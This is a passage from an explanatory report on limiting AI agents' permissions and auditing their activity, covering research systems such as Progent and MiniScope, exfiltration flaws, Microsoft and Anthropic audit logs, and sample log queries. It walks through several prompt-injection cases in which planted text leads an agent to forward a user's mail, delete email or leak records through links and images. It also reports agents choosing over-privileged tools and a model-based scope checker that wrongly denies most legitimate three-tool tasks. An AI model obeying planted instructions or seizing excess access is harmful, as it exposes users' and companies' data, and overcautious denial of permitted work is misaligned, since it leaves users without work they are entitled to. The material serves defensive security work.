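Google offers a narrow enough scope here, which shows only when people are free or busy. But connectors often request more access than their own tools need, let alone a single task. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set their tools needed. They found six connectors with too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 of Gmail's operations and needed 32, and its Google Calendar connector had permission for 12 and needed 5. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails and events, although the connectors advertised only reading. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but an optional Google Drive scope gave Claude 45 operations when it needed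 only 27. Both companies may have changed these requests since December 2025.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents frequently select tools with higher privileges than they need, and that safety training doesn't reliably prevent this. The limit therefore has to come from outside the agent, so a person or another system has to work out which privileges each task needs.

### Rules that a model writes

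One approach is to have a language model write the rules for each task. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the running example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent handles the task like this:

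1. Before the agent reads any mail, a model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes rules that allow one action, a search for the email from Alice with that subject.
2. An ordinary program compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns something new, the model may propose new rules. The to-do list calls for reading mail and posting to Slack, so it proposes to allow both.
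4. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.
5. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to messages to that name.
6. The planted instruction leads the agent to call the tool for sending email. No rule allows it, so the program blocks the call and tells the agent to carry on with the original task.

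New rules take effect without approval only when they allow no calls that the current rules forbid. An attacker who fools the model can therefore get it to propose broader rules, but can't put them into effect without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten kinds of agent. The agent and the rule-writer both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases on AgentDojo without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because these need no forbidden action.

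The solver did not contribute to these headline figures, because the researchers imitated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion, even when the solver objected. The improvement came from the model, which mostly wrote sensible rules even after reading planted text. When the researchers kept the initial rules throughout, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases. Refusing every expansion led to a lower rate than automatic approval, and a careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. Planted text telling the model to loosen its own rules raised the success rate only marginally.

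The failures on ASB came mostly from attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. A person who didn't already know the tools would probably have made the same mistakes. Progent also requires extra model calls, one before the work starts and one or two after each tool call. It makes less difference with newer models because fewer attacks succeed without it. Attacks on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

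A model that writes rules can also refuse too much. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) at Cisco moved the decision about which scopes to grant into the authorization server. A proxy passes the user's original request to the server. When the agent asks for scopes, a model compares each tool's name and description with the user's request, and the server grants only the scopes that seem to fit.

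For the test, they took 12 public MCP servers, with up to 90 tools each, and had GPT-4o write 1,056 tasks at each of three difficulty levels, which required one, two or three tools. They then mixed correct tool requests with wrong ones, mostly for other tools from the same server. The table gives the results on the data they held back for testing.

| Tools that the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the model granted |
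|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

If an agent needs three tools and has an independent 57% chance of getting each, it gets all three in only about 19% of tasks. El Helou and colleagues found a similar result when they combined the decisions for whole tasks, with access wrongly denied in 78% of the three-tool cases. On a second dataset, whose tasks name their steps more explicitly, the model granted 86% of the needed tools. A cheaper method, which compared descriptions by similarity of meaning, refused 45% of legitimate requests even for single-tool tasks.

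This experiment used random wrong requests, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who picks a plausible one. In ForcedLeak, a tool for looking up leads would have matched a question about a lead.

A company can contain such errors by controlling when the model decides on permissions and what it can override. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which works with coding agents. CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the model sees any text from the code repository or any tool output, so text planted there can't raise the limit. Any helper agents the model starts can receive only some of those permissions. Progent lets a company add permanent rules, such as a ban on payments to new accounts, that the rules for a particular task can't override.

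### Limits worked out from a plan or a trial run

Zhu and colleagues take the decision away from the language model. Their system, MiniScope, reads the services' published documentation to learn which scopes allow which operations. The agent submits a plan, a list of the calls that it intends to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s

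Here x(s) is 1 if the solver picks scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and each call in the plan must be allowed by at least one chosen scope. The cost reflects how many operations a scope opens. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have, either once, for the session, or permanently. It doesn't share the user's real credential and attaches it only to calls within the approved scopes.

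Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always work, because several scopes often allow the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A opens three operations, including the first call, and scope B opens four, including the second. Scope C opens six, including both. If the solver simply adds up the operations each scope opens, A and B total seven, so it picks C. But if A and B have two operations in common, they open only five between them, one fewer than C. The solver's choice can therefore be slightly too broad. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace this sum with another measure, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes can each be minimal while allowing different things, and then somebody has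 to decide which is less harmful.

The researchers tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared its choices with those of language models given the same information. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of permissions in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. When the stronger models made errors, they usually granted too much access. MiniScope's solver added 1% to 6% to the time a task took, while asking a model cost about $0.063 per request on tasks involving several services.

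The MiniScope paper doesn't measure attack success or task completion. It argues from the design that a planted instruction can't gain a new scope without the user's approval. This is sound, but it doesn't cover an instruction that stays within a scope the agent already has. The agent also supplies the plan, so if it has already read planted text, it can include the attacker's step. In ForcedLeak, the scope for reading one lead would normally allow reading the others, so MiniScope would have let the look-up through.

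*SkillScope* (2026) works out the limits before the agent starts. It examines *skills*, which are shared packages of instructions and code that people write for agents. It lists what each skill does, replays tasks to find actions they don't require, and changes the skill to restrict those actions. It judged 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%) to have more privilege than their tasks required. Its restrictions cut the number of unneeded actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed their legitimate tasks. This is the strongest measured result among the 2026 systems described here. But replays only cover the tasks someone chose to test, so the restrictions might block an unusual but legitimate request.

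### The user's request as the permission

A common objection to all these systems is that OAuth scopes are too coarse to describe a task. A scope can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending Bob $100. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes wouldn't solve this. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to pay Bob half of last night's dinner bill. The amount depends on a receipt that the assistant has yet to find in Ben's mail, so nobody can write it into a token when Ben gives his consent. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for permission with exact values, but Ben would then have to approve each payment separately.

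In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that a request should authorise the operations it implies and no others. Ben's request would permit one transfer, to Bob, of half the figure on the receipt. PAuth splits the request into descriptions of what each service should expect, and an ordinary program, rather than a model, checks the calls as they happen. Of the designs described here, it grants the narrowest permissions, since it can tie the amount of a payment to the receipt it came from.

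Setting permissions per task relies on the request being clear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into parts can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may produce broader permissions than the user meant. "Settle up with Bob" could refer to one dinner or a year of dinners. Users also paste text from web pages and emails into their requests, and that text can contain instructions.

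Progent gets some of this precision without changing OAuth, because its rules cover the arguments of a call as well as the tool. The token stays as broad as before, so these finer limits hold only for calls that pass through Progent. MiniScope has the same weakness.

### Limits that a person sets in advance

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model has no say in which actions are allowed. For each task, a person reviews a list of permitted actions and the records those actions may touch, and the agent can't add to it. The service checks every request against the list before acting and refuses any that don't match. The experiment compares this setup with a broad token that is valid, unexpired and meant for the right service, but has no limit on actions or records.

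One version also ties the token to a secret key, so the agent must prove with each request that it holds the key. This version behaved as intended in all eight planned test cases, including a stolen token without the key, a repeated request and an action outside the list. The researchers stress that these tests show only that the checks work, not that a system could work out such a list from a user's words.

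Written limits suit an assistant that does one job repeatedly, like Ana's complaint sorter, but work poorly for a general assistant, because nobody can write a list for every question employees might ask. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes in such policies, and that a defence with exact checks is only as good as its rules.

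The main results so far measure different things, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| System | Source of the limits | Attacks | Task completion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the user's request and later tool results | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | About the same | One or two model calls per tool call |
| Cisco's matching by meaning | A model, from the user's request | No attack test | Access wrongly denied in 78% of three-tool cases | One model call per requested tool |
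| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan | No attack test | Not measured | 1% to 6% more time, plus approval prompts |
| SkillScope | Replays of tasks | 88.56% fewer unneeded actions | Preserved | Replays for each skill |

### Approval prompts

Several of these systems pass their hard cases to the user, who may approve without reading. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an assistant connected to Gmail. Depending on the simulated user's habits, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests. A security-conscious user saw about a quarter as many prompts as a system that asks about every operation would have produced. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, but by then had granted the agent every scope, giving it the same access as a broad token.

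Zhu and colleagues' example of MiniScope at work also shows how an approval can go wrong. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent needs permission to send and to delete, so MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail. The user expects a prompt, because sending a reply does need permission. To catch the attack, they have to notice the word "delete". If they refuse, the task stops and the reply isn't sent.

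Progent prompts for approval less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to the rules were expansions that needed approval, though this figure isn't directly comparable with MiniScope's, which is a share of requests. A company can also have Progent refuse every expansion automatically, which removes the prompts but blocks some legitimate work. Automatic refusal probably makes sense for an assistant that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

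The prompt should also include what the user needs to judge the request. "Send this summary to eve@evil.com" gives Ben a chance to object, while a request for access to Gmail doesn't. Zhu and colleagues kept their permissions coarse because they feared that people would stop reading detailed ones. A system could avoid some of that by asking about recipients only when they are new.

### Checks on recipients and outgoing connections

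Even a token with the narrowest possible permissions doesn't control what the agent does with the data it reads. If the employee had asked for the email addresses of all new leads, the agent would have needed every record that the attacker wanted, so only a check on where the data was being sent could have stopped the leak.

Progent can make such a check when the data leaves through a tool call, as with the rule that allows Slack messages only to the user. But the image in ForcedLeak was part of the agent's answer and loaded when the answer appeared on the employee's screen. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks on an agent's text output. Progent could still have limited the agent to the one lead that the employee asked about. For AgentDojo, however, the researchers allowed all read-only tools they considered harmless, and a company that put looking up leads on such a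 list would have lost that protection too.

The name of a permitted recipient must come from a trustworthy source. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that may authorise one. A company directory can supply Carla's address once Ben has asked the assistant to write to her. An email that asks for a copy to go to another address can't authorise that copy, however official it looks. Permissions can also go out of date, so the system should check again before it sends a queued message, in case Carla has since left the company.

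Salesforce's Trusted URLs check outgoing connections regardless of what the model has read. Such a list needs upkeep, as the expired domain showed. It also shouldn't include services where anyone can open an account, such as public file-sharing sites, because an attacker can have the agent upload the records to the attacker's own folder.

Data can also leave through another company's servers. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a flaw from July 2025 in Anthropic's MCP server for Slack. Planted text could make an agent post a link with private data in its address. Slack then fetched the link to show a preview, which delivered the data to the attacker. A rule on the agent's network connections would have missed this, because the request came from Slack. Preventing it would have required inspecting links in outgoing messages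 or turning the previews off. Anthropic archived the server without patching it. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which an attacker could trigger with an email that the victim never opened. Microsoft fixed it.

Kolhe argues that these flaws have the same cause as a much more ordinary leak that involves no attacker. A finance chief connects an agent to a Slack channel with their own credentials, so the agent can read everything the finance chief can. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget, the agent answers in the channel with the chief executive's salary.

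The proposed remedy is to work out who will see an answer before the agent fetches anything, and to issue a token only for data that all of them may read:

access for a shared answer = (rights of the first reader) ∩ (rights of the second reader) ∩ …

The salary file would then never reach the model, so no instruction, planted or not, could make the model repeat it. This is a stronger safeguard than scanning finished answers for confidential details, since a scanner can miss a figure that the model has rounded or put into words.

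Kolhe leads strategy for AI agent products at Okta, which sells tools for this, and the article includes no tests. The formula also has limits. In a channel with 200 members, the overlap in permissions may cover little more than the staff handbook. People who join later can read old answers. If someone shared the salary file with all staff by mistake, everyone in the channel has permission to read it, so the formula allows it.

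A customer outside the company has no rights in its systems, so the overlap is empty and the agent couldn't even send a price quotation. For outside recipients, a company needs a different rule, such as a list of the records each customer may receive, with a person approving anything else. That rule would still have stopped ForcedLeak, because the owner of a $5 domain would have had no such list.

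## What the audit logs of a connected assistant show

After a leak, a company has to work out what the assistant read, for whom, and whether anybody asked it to. The evidence is in *audit logs*, the records that a system keeps of who did what and when. At least two companies log a connected assistant's activity, the one that holds the data and the one that runs the assistant, and an investigator usually needs both sets of logs.

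### The records of one file read

Suppose Ben connects Claude to Microsoft 365 on November 2. At 10:14 on November 24, he asks Claude what penalty a supplier's contract sets for late delivery, and Claude opens the contract in SharePoint. This leaves traces in five places:

1. Entra's sign-in log has an entry for November 2, when Ben signed in on Microsoft's page, and should have another for each time Claude's servers got a new token for him.
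2. The Microsoft Graph activity log has an entry for each web request that the connector sent to Graph. According to Microsoft, this includes the address requested, the token's scopes and the size of the response. To query this log, a company must first have it sent to a Log Analytics workspace, Microsoft's database for logs.
3. The Microsoft 365 audit log has an entry for the operation on the file. When somebody opens a file, the operation is called FileAccessed.
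4. Anthropic's Activity Feed, which companies read through its Compliance API, has an entry for the day Ben connected Microsoft 365 and another for the start of the chat.
5. The stored chat contains Ben's question, Claude's tool call and the text that came back.

| Record | Person | Application | File | Time | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in log | Yes | Yes | No | Of each sign-in or new token | No |
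| Graph activity log | As an ID | As an ID | In the web address, often as an ID | Of each request | No |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | Yes | Optional | Yes | Of the operation | No |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Yes | Claude | No | Of the connection and the chat | No |
| Stored chat | Yes | Claude | In the tool call or its result | Of the conversation | Yes |

Ben's question is recorded only in the chat, which may be deleted before the other records. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives a six-year retention period for the Activity Feed, but the settings at Ben's company determine how long chats are kept. If the company deletes chats after 30 days, an investigator who starts in January can find out that Claude opened the contract for Ben, but not what he asked.

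Enterprise customers can also export an audit log from Claude's settings. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, the export covers 180 days and omits chat titles and content. The documented events include none for connectors or tool calls, so the export would show that Ben started a conversation but nothing about SharePoint.

The Activity Feed is more detailed, but according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, recording begins only when the company first enables the Compliance API, and with few exceptions earlier activity never appears. The feed records connector set-up, including new MCP servers, changed tool restrictions and attempts to get a token through the employer's identity provider. For Anthropic's agents Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session records that contain prompts, responses and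 the content of tool calls together.

Some entries in the feed are easy to misread. An entry can list Ben as the actor when an Anthropic process did something on his behalf. An entry for a viewed chat means that a Claude app loaded the chat, possibly in the background, but doesn't prove that anyone read it. The feed has no deletion entry when the company's retention policy deletes a chat, so a missing deletion entry doesn't prove that the chat still exists.

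### Joining the records

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Introduces Linkable Token Identifiers for Audit Events* (2025) describes a July 2025 change that made Microsoft's logs easier to connect. Entra now gives each sign-in a session ID, and every token from that sign-in inherits it. Each access token also has a unique ID. Microsoft tells investigators to find either ID in the sign-in log and then search for it in the Graph, SharePoint, Exchange and Teams logs.

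Ben signed in on November 2, and the tokens that Claude's servers have obtained since then should all have that session's ID. Searching for it would return three weeks of connector activity, perhaps along with other work that Ben did in his browser under the same sign-in. Searching for a token ID narrows the results to the lifetime of one access token. If Ben asked several questions in that time, the investigator has to compare the time of each file read with the times in the chat.

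Mail may be harder to trace than files. Microsoft warns that some aggregated entries in the Exchange log lack these identifiers, and the log uses an aggregated record type for reading mail.

Microsoft's and Anthropic's logs don't seem to share an identifier, so the investigator has to match them by person and time. Anthropic recommends combining its records by its own user ID, because an employee's email address can change. Microsoft's entries list Ben's sign-in name, so the investigator must first find his Anthropic user ID.

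Microsoft receives the connector's requests from the network addresses of Anthropic's servers, while the feed normally records the address of the device on which Ben uses Claude. If somebody hijacked Ben's Claude account, the requests would look normal to Microsoft, and an unfamiliar address in the feed might be the best clue.

### What Microsoft's log contains

Anthropic tells customers that their Microsoft 365 audit log covers every Graph call the connector makes, with the time, user, operation and resource. ad-cloud-sec rates this evidence as weak. If an administrator searches colleagues' files with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal investigations, the log includes the case, the search terms and the people whose data the search covered. If an administrator uses PowerShell, a command-line tool, the log includes the commands and shows that an administrator ran them. If someone reads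 the files through Claude, the log shows what the researcher calls a Graph call "from service principal only".

Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema*, which defines the log's fields, settles part of this.

| Field | Content | Required in a file entry? |
|---|---|---|
| UserId | Sign-in name of the person who acted | Yes |
| Operation | What happened, such as FileAccessed | Yes |
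| SiteUrl and SourceFileName | The site and the file's name | Yes |
| ClientIP | Network address, sometimes that of an application's server | Yes |
| ClientAppId and ClientAppName | The application that acted for the user | No |
| APIId | The route to the data, such as Microsoft Graph | No |
| AADSessionId and UniqueTokenId | The session and the token | No |

Anthropic is right about the user, operation and resource, since a file entry must contain all three. The connector uses delegated access, so UserId should be Ben's own sign-in name. The researcher therefore understates what the log contains, but is right about purpose, because no field records why somebody opened a file. An administrator who uses Claude to browse a colleague's documents leaves much the same entry as one looking for a template.

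An investigator may find some of that context elsewhere. Microsoft's log records a SiteCollectionAdminAdded operation when somebody becomes an administrator of a SharePoint site. If Carla made herself an administrator of the finance site on Monday and Claude opened a salary file there for her on Tuesday, an investigator who saw both entries would interpret the second very differently than if they had seen it alone. If she added herself last spring, the first entry may already have expired.

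Anthropic's description also doesn't clearly distinguish between two Microsoft logs. The Graph activity log, which a company has to set up separately, records every Graph request. The Microsoft 365 audit log records operations such as opening or changing a file. A search that returns a few sentences from a document without opening it will appear in the Graph activity log, but Microsoft's definition of the FileAccessed operation doesn't make clear whether it also appears in the audit log.

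Neither Anthropic's guide nor the researcher's post includes a sample log entry from the connector, and all of Microsoft's fields for identifying the application are marked optional. If those fields are empty, a file that Claude opened for Ben may look like one he opened himself, apart from the network address. A company should look at a real entry from its own connector before relying on the logs. Entries can also be missing. In 2025, a flaw left some of Microsoft Copilot's file reads unlogged.

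### Labels on what Claude writes

The label on emails that Claude sends is a header, a line of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Anthropic currently puts no such label on files, calendar entries or Teams messages.

Suppose a colleague disputes a Teams message, sent in Ben's name, that cancelled an order. The message doesn't show whether Ben or Claude typed it. The investigator has to look for the connector's application in the Teams audit log, where that field is optional and may be empty, or for a matching tool call in Ben's chats. With an email, anyone who has the message, including the customer who received it, can check the header.

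The label shows that an agent sent the message, but not who wanted it sent. An email that Ben dictated and one that Claude sent because of a planted instruction would have the same label. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the chat, including the text Claude read before it wrote the tool call.

### Whose name is in the token

A log can only record the identities that reach it, so much depends on what the token contains. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two arrangements. With *impersonation*, the token identifies only the user, and the service can't distinguish the agent from that person. With *delegation*, the token identifies both. Its contents might look like this:

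```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "sub": "ben@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "contract-assistant" },
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service it is for, and "exp" is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the user on whose behalf the request is made, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the party making it. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, and it would identify only Ben to the file service.

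This kind of delegation is narrower than *delegated access*, which means only that the user's rights limit the application. An application with delegated access can use a token that makes it look exactly like the user. Microsoft's system is somewhere in between. Its log has fields for the user and the application, so an entry can contain both Ben and the Claude connector, but it has no field for the particular chat or the model version.

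The contract assistant can also hand work, such as a translation, to a second agent. The standard then lets the issuing server nest one "act" claim inside another, with the translator in the outer claim and the contract assistant in the inner one. A service that logs the whole claim can reconstruct the chain of agents. Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, so the service bases its access decision on the user and the current actor.

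Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, South (2025) argues that companies should replace this impersonation with delegation. The checkpoint that every request passes through would read the user's and the agent's identities from the token and write both to the log.

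### How a shared service account hides the person

When an assistant uses a shared service account, the log records the account but not the person who made the request. In SharePoint, the user field can contain "app@sharepoint", which Microsoft uses when an application with organisation-wide permissions performed the action.

If Ben's company built its assistant on such an account, the investigator would have to use timestamps to match each file read to a question in the assistant's own log. Suppose 1,000 employees each ask ten questions at random moments in an eight-hour day, and each question opens one file. On average, about 1.7 other questions fall within any five seconds. An investigator who can align the two logs only to within five seconds would have more than one possible match about 82% of the time. If the assistant's log is gone, the investigator can't identify who asked the question.

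Developers can make it easier to trace a call to an employee by having the assistant attach a request number to each call and write the same number next to the employee's name in its own log. This works only if the file service records the number, and the investigator still has to trust that the assistant's program identified the right employee.

### Borrowed identities and agents' own

An agent can use its user's identity or have one of its own. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector uses only the user's identity, so the agent can't open anything that the employee can't, and nobody has to maintain a second set of permissions. The company can also cut off the agent by closing the employee's account. Services that already support ordinary user sign-in need few changes.

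Running an agent under its user's identity causes problems when the agent does more than answer that user's questions. An agent that needs one folder may get access to everything its user can open. If it works overnight, the log shows its user opening files at three in the morning. In a team channel, the agent isn't acting for any single employee, and South finds that no widely used protocol supports agents that act for a group.

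An agent with its own identity can have narrower rights than any employee, and the company can shut it down without locking Ben out. Its token can also include details such as the model, provider and version, so after a faulty update an investigator could search for everything that version did.

But such an agent is in some ways another service account. If it has its own rights, anyone who can give it instructions may be able to use them, as with the payroll assistant that revealed a colleague's salary. Each agent also adds an identity that somebody must review and eventually close. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million identities in companies that found 144 belonging to programs for every one belonging to a person. They also point out that a credential can verify what an agent is but not what it will do, and that many copies of one agent can run at once.

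South also raises a privacy objection, because the records that let an auditor trace an agent across services can be used to build a detailed profile of its user. Ben's questions to Claude might reveal a health problem or a plan to leave the company. The key that gives access to every employee's chats therefore needs its own protection. Anthropic logs each call to the Compliance API, so a company can check who has read its records.

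For an assistant that answers one employee's questions, a delegation token seems the better choice, because it limits the assistant to the employee's rights and still identifies the agent. The case for a separate identity is stronger when an agent does one job with no particular user behind it, like Ana's complaint sorter. South likewise expects some agents to switch between acting for a user and acting alone.

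Few companies had reached either arrangement by the spring of 2026. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, less than half the share that run them on shared API keys. In their review of standards, none covered an agent's identity from creation to closure. OAuth handled one step of delegation well but not a chain of agents. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, combined many of the pieces, but its security sections were unfinished. The US standards agency NIST had published only a concept paper.

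Products are ahead of the standards. Microsoft and Okta both sell systems that register agents and manage them much like employees, although South warns that such systems don't yet work well together. Microsoft Entra's sign-in log now has an "Agent" column that can record the type of agent and the application it belongs to. Enterprise-managed authorization identifies the employee and the application, which shows that Ben used Claude but not which of his chats or agents made the request.

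### Queries for an auditor

An auditor can check a connector with a handful of searches.

First, to see who has connected, the auditor searches the Entra sign-in log for the connector's two application IDs and compares the names with the list of approved users. ad-cloud-sec provides a query that finds people with administrator roles among them. The query depends on a table of user roles that stays empty unless the company has turned on a particular feature of Microsoft's security monitoring. If the table is empty, the query returns nothing, which can be mistaken for a finding that no administrators have connected. The query also searches only the main sign-in table, while Microsoft keeps automatic renewals in a separate one. Unless the auditor searches both tables, the results will omit any administrator who connected before the log's oldest entry and whose connection has renewed itself since.

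The second search is for what the connector opened. The auditor filters the Microsoft 365 audit log for the connector's application ID and groups the results by person and site. If a salesperson's assistant opened forty files on the personnel site, that is worth investigating, although the cause may be an old sharing mistake.

A third search uses the same filter to find changes, with operations such as FileModified, FileDeleted and SharedLinkCreated. The auditor should compare the results with Anthropic's Activity Feed, which shows when an administrator loosened the restriction on a tool. A burst of file changes is easier to explain if it comes just after such an entry.

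The fourth is for test deployments that reach production accounts. The company needs a list of the application IDs of its test assistants and a list of the synthetic accounts they may use. Microsoft's documentation has no ready-made query for this, but its tables contain the necessary columns:

```
let TestApps = dynamic(["id-of-test-assistant"]);
let Synthetic = dynamic(["dora@example.com"]);
union SigninLogs, AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs
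| where TimeGenerated > ago(30d)
| where AppId in (TestApps)
| where UserPrincipalName !in~ (Synthetic)
| summarize SignIns = count(), Latest = max(TimeGenerated)
    by AppDisplayName, UserPrincipalName
```

This query searches 30 days of sign-ins to the production tenant, keeps those by test assistants, removes the synthetic accounts, and counts the remaining sign-ins for each person. Each row in the result represents a real employee whose account a test assistant has used or tried to use.

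A test assistant with application access signs in without a user, so its sign-ins appear in a different table, AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs. Any successful sign-in there by a test application needs an explanation. A search for these sign-ins should find cases like the old test application that Midnight Blizzard took over at Microsoft.

Both searches miss a test assistant that isn't on the list, or one that shares its application ID with the production version. The auditor can also search for sign-ins by any application from the staging servers' network addresses. This finds a connector that Ana registered herself, if her staging server contacts Entra directly. Connections to services outside Microsoft don't appear in Entra's log. For a Gmail account, for example, the auditor has to repeat the search in Google's log.

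Before trusting an empty result, the auditor should create events that the searches ought to find. One employee asks Claude to open a marker document in SharePoint, and another connects a test assistant to an ordinary work account that holds nothing sensitive. Within a day or so, the audit log should show the document being opened, with the right person, file and application, and the test query should return the new connection. If either is missing, there is a gap in the logs or a mistake in the query.
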